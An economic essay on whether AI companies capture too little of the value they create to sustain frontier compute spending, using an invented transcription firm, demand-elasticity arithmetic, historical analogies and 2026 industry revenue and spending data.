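# Could weak value capture by AI sellers slow frontier compute investment?

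## The argument and the flow of money behind it

Companies that build artificial intelligence systems spend heavily long before their customers pay them. A frontier lab, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable AI models, needs very large numbers of specialised chips working together for a single training run. Most of those chips sit in data centres that belong to hyperscalers, the few companies that operate the largest data centres: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta and, in most counts, Oracle. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that was unrelated to AI, since Amazon's total includes more than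 its cloud business, but AI is the reason the sum has grown so fast.

Investors expect their money back with a profit, and the buyers of AI services are the most obvious source. It is unclear whether they will pay enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called this "the most fair criticism" of the moment, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026).

One ground for doubt is that AI may do less for its buyers than they hoped. When the consultancy Bain surveyed large companies, Axios reports, their savings from AI came in well below their projections. The doubt at issue here is a different one, and it would survive even if AI turned out to be as useful as its makers hope. Value capture is the share of the economic value a product creates that its seller keeps as revenue or profit. A product can be worth a great deal to its users and still earn its seller very little. If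 AI is such a product, trouble could travel from the price of AI services to the size of training runs in five links:

1. Sellers of AI keep little of the value their products create, because competition pushes prices down and because cheap AI shrinks some of the markets it enters.
2. Their revenue falls short of what investors need.
3. Outside finance becomes scarce, as lenders and shareholders ask for better terms or stay away.
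4. Hyperscalers and their smaller rivals slow their capital spending.
5. Frontier labs, with fewer new chips to use, enlarge their training runs more slowly.

The conclusion needs all five links, and each can fail while the others hold. Someone who thought each link 80 per cent likely, given the links before it, should put the chance of all five holding at about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). That estimate covers only this route to a slowdown. In *Follow the Money*, the investor Newton (2026) treats a conflict over Taiwan as a separate danger. Such a conflict would cut the supply of computing power however well AI was selling, because the manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips there.

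### One small company's accounts

In an invented example, Harrow Records transcribes old handwritten property deeds for law firms. A firm that uses its own clerk spends $200 on the clerk's time for each bundle of deeds. Harrow scans the bundle, runs the images through an AI lab's model and charges $50.

If the two transcriptions are equally good, a sensible law firm would pay at most $200, so Harrow creates $200 of value with each bundle. It captures $50 of that, and the law firm keeps the other $150. Economists call the buyer's share consumer surplus. On 10,000 bundles a year, Harrow creates $2 million of value and captures $500,000, or a quarter.

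That quarter is Harrow's revenue, from which it pays $200,000 for staff and rent and $100,000 to the lab. The remaining $200,000 is its operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it pays for investment. But Harrow also bought scanning machines for $600,000 at the start of the year. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, so Harrow's is minus $400,000 in its first year, and it borrows that amount.

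Its accounts will still show a profit. Accountants spread the price of a machine over the years it lasts, and the amount charged to each year is depreciation. If the scanners last five years, depreciation is $120,000 a year and Harrow's profit before tax and interest is $80,000. If better scanners make them obsolete after three years, depreciation is $200,000 a year and the profit disappears, even with the same customers and prices. Owners of AI chips face the same uncertainty about how long their machines will be worth running. They also face the cash problem. Fitzgerald records that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

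Suppose a competitor opens and Harrow has to cut its price to $30. Each bundle still saves a law firm $200 of a clerk's time, so the value created does not change. Harrow's revenue drops to $300,000, its share of the value to 15 per cent and its operating cash flow to zero, but it still has to repay the loan for its scanners. The law firms gain the $200,000 that Harrow loses. To bring its revenue back to $500,000, Harrow would need two-thirds more bundles, and there may not be that many old deeds that people want transcribed. Its lender will be more cautious about financing the next company that transcribes deeds.

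### Where a customer's payment goes

Of each $50 that a law firm pays, Harrow passes $10 to the lab. Labs charge mostly by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes. Application companies commonly pay labs this way. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, was Anthropic's largest customer in 2025, according to a report by the news outlet The Information cited in *AI Is A Money Trap*. Newton looked for application companies that pay for their own computing power at scale, without going through a lab, and found almost none.

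The lab spends part of the $10 on staff and a large part on compute, the computing power it rents from a cloud provider. Often a cloud provider has already taken a fee, because many customers buy Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*.

Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, whereas Anthropic has signed take-or-pay contracts, which require it to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. Its contracts with Google and Amazon run well into the 2030s. Anthropic can end them only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, according to Zinner (2026) in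 *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. To reduce this mismatch, Anthropic has been offering business customers discounts if they sign multi-year deals with a fixed minimum. So far the mismatch has worked in Anthropic's favour because its revenue has grown faster than its compute bill, but it would hurt the company if prices fell.

The lab then pays the cloud provider, which may be a hyperscaler or a neocloud, a younger company that borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out. The provider pays for electricity and often rents the building from a separate landlord. Its largest cost is the chips, which it bought from Nvidia or another chip maker well before Harrow's customer paid anything. Newton points out that the chip maker books the whole sale as revenue at once, while the cloud provider spreads the cost over five years or more. If orders fell, the chip maker's earnings would drop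 immediately, and the cloud provider would keep charging depreciation on chips it had already bought.

A lender advanced money to the cloud provider early on and is now waiting for interest that depends, several steps back, on law firms' work on deeds. Interest is a heavy expense for neoclouds. According to figures in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?* (Tunguz, 2026), CoreWeave, one of the largest, made an operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 but a net loss after interest.

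| Who pays | Whom | For what | Money that flows the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | Application company | A finished task | None |
| Application company | Frontier lab | Tokens | Little |
| Frontier lab | Cloud provider | Rented compute | Share purchases, loans, purchases of the lab's models |
| Cloud provider | Chip maker | Chips | Nvidia's investments in neoclouds |
| Cloud provider | Lender | Interest and repayment | The original loan |

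### Suppliers who own part of their customer

Amazon and Google both rent computing power to Anthropic, and when Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 the two held more than a quarter of the company, as Lichtenberg reports. They also sell AI models that compete with Claude. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Amazon and Google's shares do not give them control, because they belong to a non-voting class that Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as held mainly by "strategic business partners".

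Microsoft is in a similar position with OpenAI. It paid for its stake partly in credits that OpenAI spends on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, as Newton notes. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was bringing Microsoft more quarterly revenue than Windows licences and Surface computers did, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

Some suppliers also lend. Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and finances the rent on them, and the interest compounds, so Anthropic need not pay it in cash as it falls due (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Google has promised Anthropic more money, but the contract lets it defer part of that money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Weak revenue could therefore delay Anthropic's funding, though Zinner adds that Anthropic says it has always exceeded the targets.

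These loops make the industry's sales hard to add up. Harrow's $10 counts as revenue for Harrow and again for the lab, and whatever the lab passes on counts a third time at the cloud provider. Newton therefore separates outside money from money that only moves between AI companies. Outside money is either what final customers pay or what investors put in, and the advertising profits that Google spends on data centres count as investment. He sees nothing improper in the circular deals as long as nobody presents the circulating money as a reason for outsiders to invest more. That seems right, but the loops tie the companies' fortunes together. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, Amazon could lose rent and would also have to mark down its Anthropic shares, on which it has booked gains without receiving cash.

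### Where the chain can break

It is unsettled whether AI sellers capture little of the value they create. The analyst Patience (2026) argues in *Edition 15* that open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, limit what the labs can charge even if few buyers switch to them. But Tunguz, a venture investor who models some of his numbers, reports that the price of renting AI chips was rising in late 2026, and a seller short of capacity has little reason to cut prices. He adds that higher rents help the whole industry only if final customers will pay more. Otherwise, application companies, labs and neoclouds are competing for a fixed sum. The very high margins of chip and memory makers don't settle the question, because hyperscalers pay for those chips largely with profits from other businesses and with investors' money.

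Even a small share of the value may bring in enough revenue if the total value is very large. Newton's test is whether the cash profit from selling tokens exceeds the depreciation on everything that cloud providers have built. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, think the foundations of the buildout look unstable by this kind of test. But hyperscalers need less revenue if they build less, so a modest slowdown in spending would partly close the gap.

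Even if AI revenue disappoints, companies may still have money to invest in compute. Hyperscalers have large businesses outside AI, and Amazon's management told investors in October 2026, "We can fund this plan", although Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that the effect of the spending on cash flow was by then unsettling shareholders. Labs also have savings. Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic still held most of the money it had ever raised when it filed to go public. Finally, expensive financing slows capital spending only if managers respond by spending less. Managers who think the prize is large enough, or who fear a rival will take it, can keep building at returns their shareholders dislike.

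### Compute for training and compute for customers

Capital spending doesn't translate directly into training runs, because the chips in a data centre are used for both training and serving. Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. A lab does it before the model earns anything, along with a great deal of experimental computation to find out what to train. Serving, which engineers call inference, is the computation that happens every time a customer uses the finished model, so it grows with use. Harrow's $10 pays for serving. If the lab charges more than serving costs, it can put the surplus towards the next training run.

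Anthropic books the compute that serves its customers as a cost of revenue and the compute for developing future models as research. In the first half of 2026, the research bill was much larger, according to Kahn. So a lab's training budget does not follow directly from its sales in the same quarter. Managers set it and can cut it at short notice, whereas a data centre needs years of use to pay for itself.

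Frontier training and total capital spending could therefore move in opposite directions. A lab that is short of cash could shrink its next run while hyperscalers keep building for other customers. An overbuild, meaning investment in capacity beyond what customers will pay for at prices that cover its cost, could have the reverse effect, because cloud providers with idle chips would lower their rents and a lab with savings could train more for the same money. Labs have capacity to bid for, since Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that the leading labs together probably used only a minority of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though the shares of OpenAI and Anthropic were growing. A lab can also get more out of the chips it has by improving its algorithms. Forecasters often work with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from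 better algorithms, and it can keep rising for a while even when training compute does not.

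## How AI can shrink the spending it sells into

People who doubt that AI will repay its investors often call it deflationary, and they use the word for three different effects. Each takes money from a different kind of company, so evidence for one does little to support the others.

One way AI can shrink this spending is through competition among its sellers. When several labs offer models that do a job about equally well, buyers move to the cheapest, and the price falls towards the cost of serving them. Harrow Records likewise had to cut its price when a competitor opened. This has gone furthest among makers of open-weight models. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimates that open models do about a third of the world's AI work and collect about 4 per cent of the money, according to *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* in Tech Policy Press. By the same figures, sellers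 of closed models do two-thirds of the work and collect nearly all the money, so price competition has not yet affected them nearly as much.

AI's customers also compete with one another. A law firm that saves $150 on each bundle of deeds keeps the saving only until other firms buy the same service and lower their fees, which passes the saving on to people buying houses. Running Signal's *The Better AI Gets, The Less It's Worth* illustrates this with a sandwich robot. Once every shop has one, the price of a sandwich collapses, and the shops sell many more sandwiches for less money in total. Lower fees don't directly reduce what a law firm will pay Harrow, because that depends on what the clerk would cost, and a firm whose rivals have all cut their fees can hardly go back to the clerk. But law firms' total fees limit what they can spend on AI, and passing savings on to clients can lower that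 total.

The remaining effect is on the hyperscalers' older businesses, whose profits pay for much of the data-centre buildout. Google earns its money mainly from advertisements, many of them beside search results, and someone who gets an answer from a chatbot doesn't click on them. OpenAI has also started to sell advertising. Its pilot passed $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks, which is tiny beside Google's advertising business but comes from the same budgets. Microsoft sells much of its software by the seat, with one licence for each employee who uses it. Dubach (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox*, points out that if ten AI agents do the work of a hundred people, a company can keep its software and still cancel most of its seats. These losses can occur even if AI itself sells at a good price.

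### A 90 per cent price cut

Whether lower prices shrink an industry's revenue depends on how much more people buy. Price elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If the elasticity has the same value *e* at every price, the new quantity divided by the old is (new price ÷ old price)^(−e). Revenue is price times quantity, so

new revenue ÷ old revenue = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − e)

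Suppose the price falls by 90 per cent, so that the ratio of new to old price is 0.1.

| Elasticity | Quantity bought | Revenue compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 3.2 times as much | about 32% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | 100% |
| 1.5 | about 32 times as much | about 316% |

When prices fall, total spending rises if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. After a tenfold price cut, revenue would be ten times higher with an elasticity of 1.5 than with 0.5, and a forecaster could defend either number for many kinds of work. Economists have begun to measure the elasticity for tokens, but mostly over short periods and small price changes.

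The formula leaves some things out. A single seller that cuts its price takes customers from its rivals, so its own elasticity is much higher than the whole market's, and the two are easy to mix up. Elasticity also changes as prices fall. Once Harrow and its competitors have transcribed all the old deeds, no price cut will sell another bundle. Finally, higher revenue doesn't guarantee higher profit. At an elasticity of 1.5, the sellers have to deliver 32 times as much work for about three times the money, which is profitable only if their cost per unit has fallen by about as much as their price.

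### Who owned the pool before

A revenue pool is the total that customers spend each year on a kind of product or work. Before Harrow opened, the law firms it serves spent $200 of a clerk's time on each of 10,000 bundles a year, a pool of $2 million. If competition eventually brings the price down to $20 and the elasticity is 0.5, the firms will buy about 31,600 bundles a year for about $632,000. The pool shrinks by more than two-thirds, but the clerks bear the whole loss. Harrow and its competitors, which received none of the original $2 million, share the $632,000.

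OpenAI and Anthropic are in Harrow's position in most of the markets they enter. They can grow for years even as total spending in those markets shrinks, because almost all of it used to go to others. Microsoft and Google are partly in the clerks' position, since they sell some of the products that AI replaces.

If spending in a market shrinks, a forecast of AI sellers' revenue based on its original size will be too high. Someone who expects AI sellers to take a quarter of the transcription market, and measures that market by the clerks' pay, will forecast $500,000. After the market shrinks, a quarter of the remaining spending is $158,000. The forecast can also be too low, because at an elasticity of 1.5 spending grows to $6.3 million, and a quarter of that is nearly $1.6 million.

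Investors see forecasts like this for very large markets. Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026) quotes Alex Brunicki of the venture firm Backed VC, who says that if Claude does a job from start to finish, its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output". He doubted that Anthropic could hold a large share, because companies can adopt specialised models built on cheaper open ones. Alex Rampell of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz argues, in Dubach's summary, that software which completes work can move from a market of roughly $350 billion into white-collar services worth about $6 trillion. That $6 trillion is what the services cost when people perform them. If AI cut their price by 90 per cent and the elasticity of demand were 0.5, spending would fall to about $1.9 trillion.

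Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens*, calculates the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by starting with the pool of money that final customers spend on AI software and services, including finished work. He multiplies this pool by the fraction that reaches model makers, and then by the two companies' share of that fraction. He also works out how much the two would need to earn in 2036 to justify their valuations of spring 2026. If investors want 15 per cent a year and the companies end up with a quarter of their revenue as free cash, the two would need 140 per cent of a $2 trillion pool, which is impossible, 56 per cent of a $5 trillion pool, or 28 per cent of a $10 trillion pool. If investors accept 10 per cent and the companies keep 40 per cent, the shares drop to 37, 15 and 7 per cent. Peterson assumes these pool sizes rather than predicting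 them. He also warns that the size of the pool depends on what the labs charge, because higher fees bring in more from each customer but leave fewer businesses able to build on the models at a profit.

### Containers and scanners

*AI Will Not Make You Rich* (Neumann, 2025), an essay published by Colossus, makes the best-known historical case for weak value capture by comparing AI with the freight container. Neumann, a retired venture investor, uses the example of the company later called SeaLand, which launched the first container ship in 1956. Its founder, Malcom McLean, had seen that freight could move between lorry, train and ship without being unpacked, but everyone else in the trade could see this too. Once the idea began to look workable, around 1965, every large shipping line entered the business, and for years there was more capacity than cargo. The lines fought a rate war, their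 profits shrank, and they merged or formed cartels. Between 1967 and 1972 the industry spent about $10 billion on container ships, or about $80 billion in 2025 money. McLean sold out in 1969 and did well, as did one early investor, but Neumann finds it hard to name anyone else whom containers themselves made rich. The gains went to companies with goods to move, such as IKEA and Walmart, and to their customers.

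Neumann argues that surprise protects innovators. Few people outside a circle of enthusiasts took the personal computer seriously in the 1970s, which gave Apple time to establish itself before IBM arrived. By contrast, it was obvious that a thinking machine would be useful, so AI's pioneers faced large, well-funded rivals at once. He expects the largest technology firms to end up owning the few remaining model makers, and most of the value to go to consumers. Shipyards prospered from containers until demand collapsed after about 1973. Similarly, if AI companies consolidate, he thinks even a slight downturn could cause a sudden, long-lasting fall in infrastructure orders.

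The comparison is good at showing who gains, but weaker at showing how little the sellers keep. Sellers usually make more profit when there are few of them, so Neumann's outcome requires the survivors to keep competing on price. His essay also came early in a steep rise in sales. Peterson lists Anthropic's announcements of annualised revenue above $5 billion in August 2025 and above $47 billion in May 2026. Profits can stay thin while sales grow that fast, but customers were clearly paying more than a token amount for the product.

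*Profiting From Technological Innovation* (Teece, 1986) gives a more general account of who profits from an invention. If a patent or trade secret makes the invention hard for rivals to copy, the inventor can usually keep the profits. If it is easy to copy, the profits go to the owners of the complementary assets, meaning the other things a company needs to sell the invention, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service. The valuable assets are specialised, so that the invention is worth little without them, because assets that anyone can rent give no advantage.

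*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a later version of Teece's argument, opens with the CT scanner. The British company EMI invented the scanner and began selling it in the United States in 1973. EMI lost the lead within six years, and by the eighth it had left the business to companies that entered later. Teece adds that complementary assets matter most once an industry has settled on a standard design, because sellers then compete on price.

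In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj accept that patents and secrecy will not keep rivals out of the market for models for long, but they still expect a few companies to dominate it. Those companies control the complementary assets, including computing power, the systems for serving customers, private training data and user-generated information. Their main reservation is that one technology giant might give its models away to weaken the others.

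Several of those assets belong to the hyperscalers. If the profits from AI go to data centre owners rather than labs, they reach the companies paying for the buildout, so weak capture by the labs need not slow it. The profits leave the industry only when the decisive asset belongs to a customer. In a small example that Peterson describes, OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments in protein production, an automated laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo ran them, and the partners reported a 40 per cent cut in production cost. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work. It is not public whether OpenAI receives a royalty.

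### The fall in software shares

Investors acted on some of these fears in early 2026. On 30 January Anthropic released plugins that adapt Claude Cowork, its workplace assistant, to fields such as law, finance and marketing. The following Tuesday Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom each fell more than 15 per cent, as Zahn (2026) reports in *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*. The S&P 500's software and services index lost $830 billion in six trading days, according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*. The index fell more than 26 per cent from late January to its low in April.

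US software stocks then recovered. Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*, reported that they were up 5 per cent for the year by early October, after analysts had raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8 to 20.6 per cent. A November sell-off in technology shares, centred on chip makers, left them slightly down again. By then investors were distinguishing between software companies, according to Emily Herbert (2026) of the *Financial Times*, whose article Al Bayan published in Arabic. Salesforce and Adobe had lost more than 30 per cent since January and Intuit 58 per cent, while the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had gained 72 and 89 per cent.

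Share prices reflect what investors expect, and the trouble they expected had not reached the sector's earnings by the autumn. It may come later. Jose quotes Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Management, who thinks the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres will be running and AI coding may threaten software firms more seriously.

In the same episode, investors sold shares in hyperscalers because AI might earn too little, and shares in software companies because AI would replace their products. With weak value capture, they can be right about both. Vivek Arya, a Bank of America analyst cited by Dubach, thought they could not be, since AI that replaced software on a large scale would surely be earning the hyperscalers a fortune. That follows only if whoever replaces the software collects what the software used to earn. If a company cancels a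 $200 software subscription and spends $20 on tokens to do the same job, the software seller loses $200 and the AI seller gains only $20.

### Whether cheaper work means more of it

The oldest reply to this argument is from the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, although each engine burned less of it for the same work. Suppose an engine becomes twice as efficient and coal costs the same per ton. The fuel for a given amount of work now costs half as much. If people respond by buying more than twice as much work, they burn more coal and spend more on it. This happens when the elasticity is above 1, as in the last row of the table above, which is true only of some goods.

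It also assumes that fuel makes up most of the cost of the work. Harrow pays its lab $10 for each $50 bundle. If the lab cuts its token price by 90 per cent and Harrow passes on the full saving, the bundle costs $41, a cut of 18 per cent. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, law firms then order only about 35 per cent more bundles, and the lab's income from Harrow falls from $100,000 to about $13,500. Cheaper tokens raise the lab's revenue only if customers find new uses for them or use far more of them on each task, for instance by having a model check its own work many times. There are signs of that. According to Peterson, OpenAI reports that firms already using its business version of ChatGPT in June 2025 were generating about four times as many tokens by March 2026.

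If cheaper AI increases total spending, as the Jevons argument predicts, that answers the worry that AI will shrink its markets, but it doesn't determine who keeps the money. Container shipping shows the difference. Teece's *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (2018) cites an econometric study of 22 countries which found that adopting containers between 1967 and 1982 raised the value of their trade by 1,240 per cent. Demand for shipping grew enormously, but the shipping lines still earned little.

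In *Good news* (2026), Alex Immerman and Santiago Rodriguez of Andreessen Horowitz argue that a software company's value lies in things that cheap code doesn't reproduce, such as private data, a trusted brand, a product that everyone in a trade already uses, and detailed knowledge of how a particular client works. If the value lay in the code, they say, free open-source programs would have destroyed the industry long ago. They concede that AI makes it easier to switch suppliers, that profit margins may settle at a different level, and that companies selling little more than a convenient interface are in trouble. But they expect the market to grow enormously, because the world wants far more good software than it has.

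Andreessen Horowitz invests in software and AI companies, so it gains when other investors believe this. The rise in earnings forecasts by October fits its view of the incumbents so far. But the claim about growth is a prediction, and Immerman and Rodriguez don't estimate how demand responds to price. Profits for software companies also don't necessarily help the labs. The two share what the customer pays, and a software company with a strong hold on its clients can shop around for the cheapest model. At present the labs' share may be growing. An opinion article in Asia Times cites a 2026 survey by the investment firm ICONIQ in which makers of AI products expected gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) of about 52 per cent. Software companies used to keep 70 to 80 per cent, and much of the difference is spent on computing.

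### Lost wages

Some pessimists argue that if AI replaces workers, those workers will lose their wages and buy less, so the companies that buy AI will sell less and have less to spend on it. Posts imagining companies without enough customers circulated widely in 2026. Immerman and Rodriguez mention these posts but don't test the idea.

The clerk loses $200 of pay per bundle, of which Harrow receives $50 and the law firm keeps $150. Total spending falls only if the new recipients spend less of each dollar than the clerk did. Suppose the clerk spent 90 cents of every dollar, and Harrow's owners, its suppliers and the law firm's partners spend 50 cents. Spending then falls from $180 to $100 per bundle. If competition forces the law firm to pass its $150 on to house buyers, who spend the same share as the clerk did, spending falls only to $160. So passing on the savings reduces the revenue of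 AI's customers, but it also protects demand for what they sell.

The fall in spending is smaller still if the clerk finds another job, or if the money the partners save funds investment. Much of that investment now goes into data centres, so this is reassuring only while the buildout continues. The pessimists' case is strongest if AI displaces many workers quickly and the gains go mostly to the wealthy, since households would then cut spending before prices fell or new jobs appeared.

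Even if total spending held up, it could gradually shift toward businesses that buy less AI. Neumann expects that AI will make knowledge-based services cheaper and that in-person services will take up a growing share of household budgets. House buyers who save $150 on legal fees may well spend it in a restaurant, and restaurants buy far fewer tokens than law firms do.

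## How much of AI's value its sellers capture now

Harrow Records, an invented company, collects a quarter of the value it creates. The usual benchmark for real companies is about 2 per cent. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, concluded that American businesses had kept a minuscule fraction of the gain from new technology as extra profit. The benchmark figure, 2.2 per cent, comes from the 2004 working paper he was revising, which covers 1948 to 2001.

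Nordhaus could not value inventions one at a time, so he used national statistics to estimate how much of a cost saving innovators keep. A company that finds a cheaper way to make something can pass the whole saving on to its customers, or cut its price by less and keep the difference. If innovators usually kept a lot, profit margins across the economy would widen substantially when productivity grew quickly, but they widen only slightly. Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep around 7 per cent of the saving at first, and he judged that this extra profit then shrinks by about 20 per cent a year as rivals catch up. Customers continue to benefit from the saving long after the extra profit has faded.

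Suppose an innovation saves $100 a year for ever. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year, and its profit then falls by a fifth each year, to $5.60 in the second and about $4.50 in the third. At a discount rate of 9 per cent, which gives a result close to Nordhaus's estimate, those profits are worth about $24 today and the savings about $1,110, so the innovator's share is 2.2 per cent. If it could hold off rivals permanently, it would keep 7 per cent.

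Nordhaus's estimate averages over everything that raised productivity, including university research and better management, which nobody could have sold, so some industries surely do better. It also measures sellers' profit, which can be a much smaller share of the value they create than their revenue is. Harrow does $2 million worth of clerks' work at a cost of $420,000, including depreciation, which saves $1.58 million. It keeps $80,000 of that saving as profit, or 5 per cent, but its revenue of $500,000 is a quarter of the value of the work. This matters for the data-centre buildout because labs pay cloud providers out of revenue. A lab could keep only Nordhaus's 2 per cent as profit and still pay its whole compute bill.

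### What users would take to go without chatbots

Nobody seems to have worked out an equivalent figure for AI. The closest is an estimate of consumer surplus, which covers individuals who use chatbots rather than firms that buy tokens. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 2,000 American adult users in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and all similar tools for a month in exchange for one of seven randomly assigned amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refused each amount gave a demand curve, and the area under it is the average valuation, $124.50 a month. Multiplying by 115 million users and twelve months gives a surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025.

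Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare this with $14.2 billion, their figure for what the main sellers earned from consumers worldwide in 2025, which puts the sellers' share of the total under 8 per cent. An earlier comparison gave a similar result. In a *Wall Street Journal* article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson put the 2024 surplus at roughly $97 billion and the sellers' American revenue at roughly $7 billion.

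Neither ratio is reliable. The $14.2 billion traces back to a forecast by the research firm Gartner of worldwide spending on generative AI models, which may not be the same as consumer revenue. The surplus depends heavily on a small group of respondents who gave very high values. The median answer was $11.48 a month, and if every user had valued the tools at that amount, the surplus would be about $16 billion and the sellers' share nearly half. The mean is the right figure for a total, but about 12 per cent of respondents refused even $500 to give up the tools. Because the calculation caps values at $500, those people supply about $60 of the $124.50 mean. Some of them may value the tools at thousands of dollars, while others may have refused because they disliked the question.

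*What AI is actually worth*, a blog post, argues that the estimate is five to ten times too high. People typically demand far more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, by a ratio of about 7 to 1 in one review of the research. Dividing by seven cuts the surplus to roughly $24 billion. This is a serious objection. A second objection, that only about 5.6 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for a subscription, is weaker. Someone who declines to pay $20 a month is choosing between the paid version and a free one, whereas the survey behind the estimate offered a choice between chatbots and no chatbots.

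The post then compares its corrected consumer surplus of about $25 billion with annual American AI revenue of $80 billion to $100 billion, and concludes that sellers already get more than consumers do. But most of that revenue comes from businesses, which by the post's count spent $37 billion in 2025, while consumers spent about $12 billion. The comparison leaves out whatever businesses gain from AI beyond what they pay, and that gain may well be the larger part of AI's value.

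The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the survey over time, puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The increase since March came from new users. The average valuation fell slightly over those months, while the labs released much better models.

### The price of a million tokens

Businesses' spending on AI is easier to observe than their gains from it. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* describes one of the best public records of that spending, the card and invoice payments of more than 70,000 American businesses that use Ramp's payment services. The average price those businesses paid for a million tokens fell 41 per cent, from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in early September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

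Labs cut prices. OpenAI, for example, reduced the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 per cent after launch. But customers also switched to cheaper models. The most capable models' share of tokens fell from 53 per cent in August to 45 per cent in September, and some employers made cheaper models the default for their staff. A firm that buys half its tokens at $1.60 and half at $0.40 pays $1 on average. If it buys only a quarter at $1.60, its average drops to $0.70, even though no price has changed. Part of the 41 per cent therefore reflects customers' choice of cheaper models rather than discounts.

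Whatever the cause of the 41 per cent fall in the average price, customers have to buy about 69 per cent more tokens to keep the labs' revenue level. In September, Ramp doubted that volume was growing fast enough. Among the top 1 per cent of firms by AI spending, median spending fell 9.7 per cent in August, to $7,205 per employee per month, though Ramp acknowledged that engineers take holidays that month.

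The holiday explanation has held up fairly well. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the same measure had reached $10,200 by October, up 9 per cent in a month. Total AI spending also set a record, but it rose only 1.65 per cent from September, or about 22 per cent a year compounded. *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (SnipVote, 2026) puts growth at 42 per cent in July and 1.5 per cent over August and September, but it is an AI-written digest of a TechCrunch article and so a weaker source.

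Spending is also very concentrated. Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, finds that 1 per cent of businesses supply 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, and that many of them are venture-backed start-ups. The median firm spends $16.32 per employee per month. Some of customers' apparent willingness to pay therefore depends on venture funding and could disappear with it.

### Whether customers follow the price

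Total spending rises after a price cut only if the elasticity of demand is above 1. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful attempt to measure this elasticity for tokens. Three of its four authors work for Microsoft or Amazon. The paper uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. Many companies may host the same open-weight model there at different prices. Because the model's quality is the same whoever runs it, price differences between hosts and daily price changes show fairly cleanly how buyers respond to price.

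Demirer and colleagues found that when a host's price was 1 per cent lower, it sold about 1.11 per cent more tokens, with a margin of error that runs from 0.7 to 1.5 per cent. Some of those extra sales come from customers who switch from other hosts, so the market as a whole must respond less to price than any one host's customers do. They conclude that cheaper tokens are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. They leave open what happens over years, since firms need time to find uses for cheap AI, and they note how fast token volumes have grown.

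An elasticity barely above 1 is surprisingly low for identical products, since it suggests that buyers don't rush to the cheapest seller. Part of the response also comes from OpenRouter's software, which picks the host for customers who have not chosen one. The estimate leaves out closed models because they cost the same from every seller, but those models bring in nearly all the revenue.

For a closed lab, the best evidence is cruder. Peterson cites data from the cloud platform Vercel, where OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled between June and July 2026 while the value of those tokens at published prices rose by about 15 per cent. If lower prices had caused the whole increase in volume, the price elasticity of demand for OpenAI's tokens would be about 1.3. Lower prices probably did not cause all of it, because some customers would have bought more anyway and others switched from rivals.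 Switching helps OpenAI but does not add to what the industry earns.

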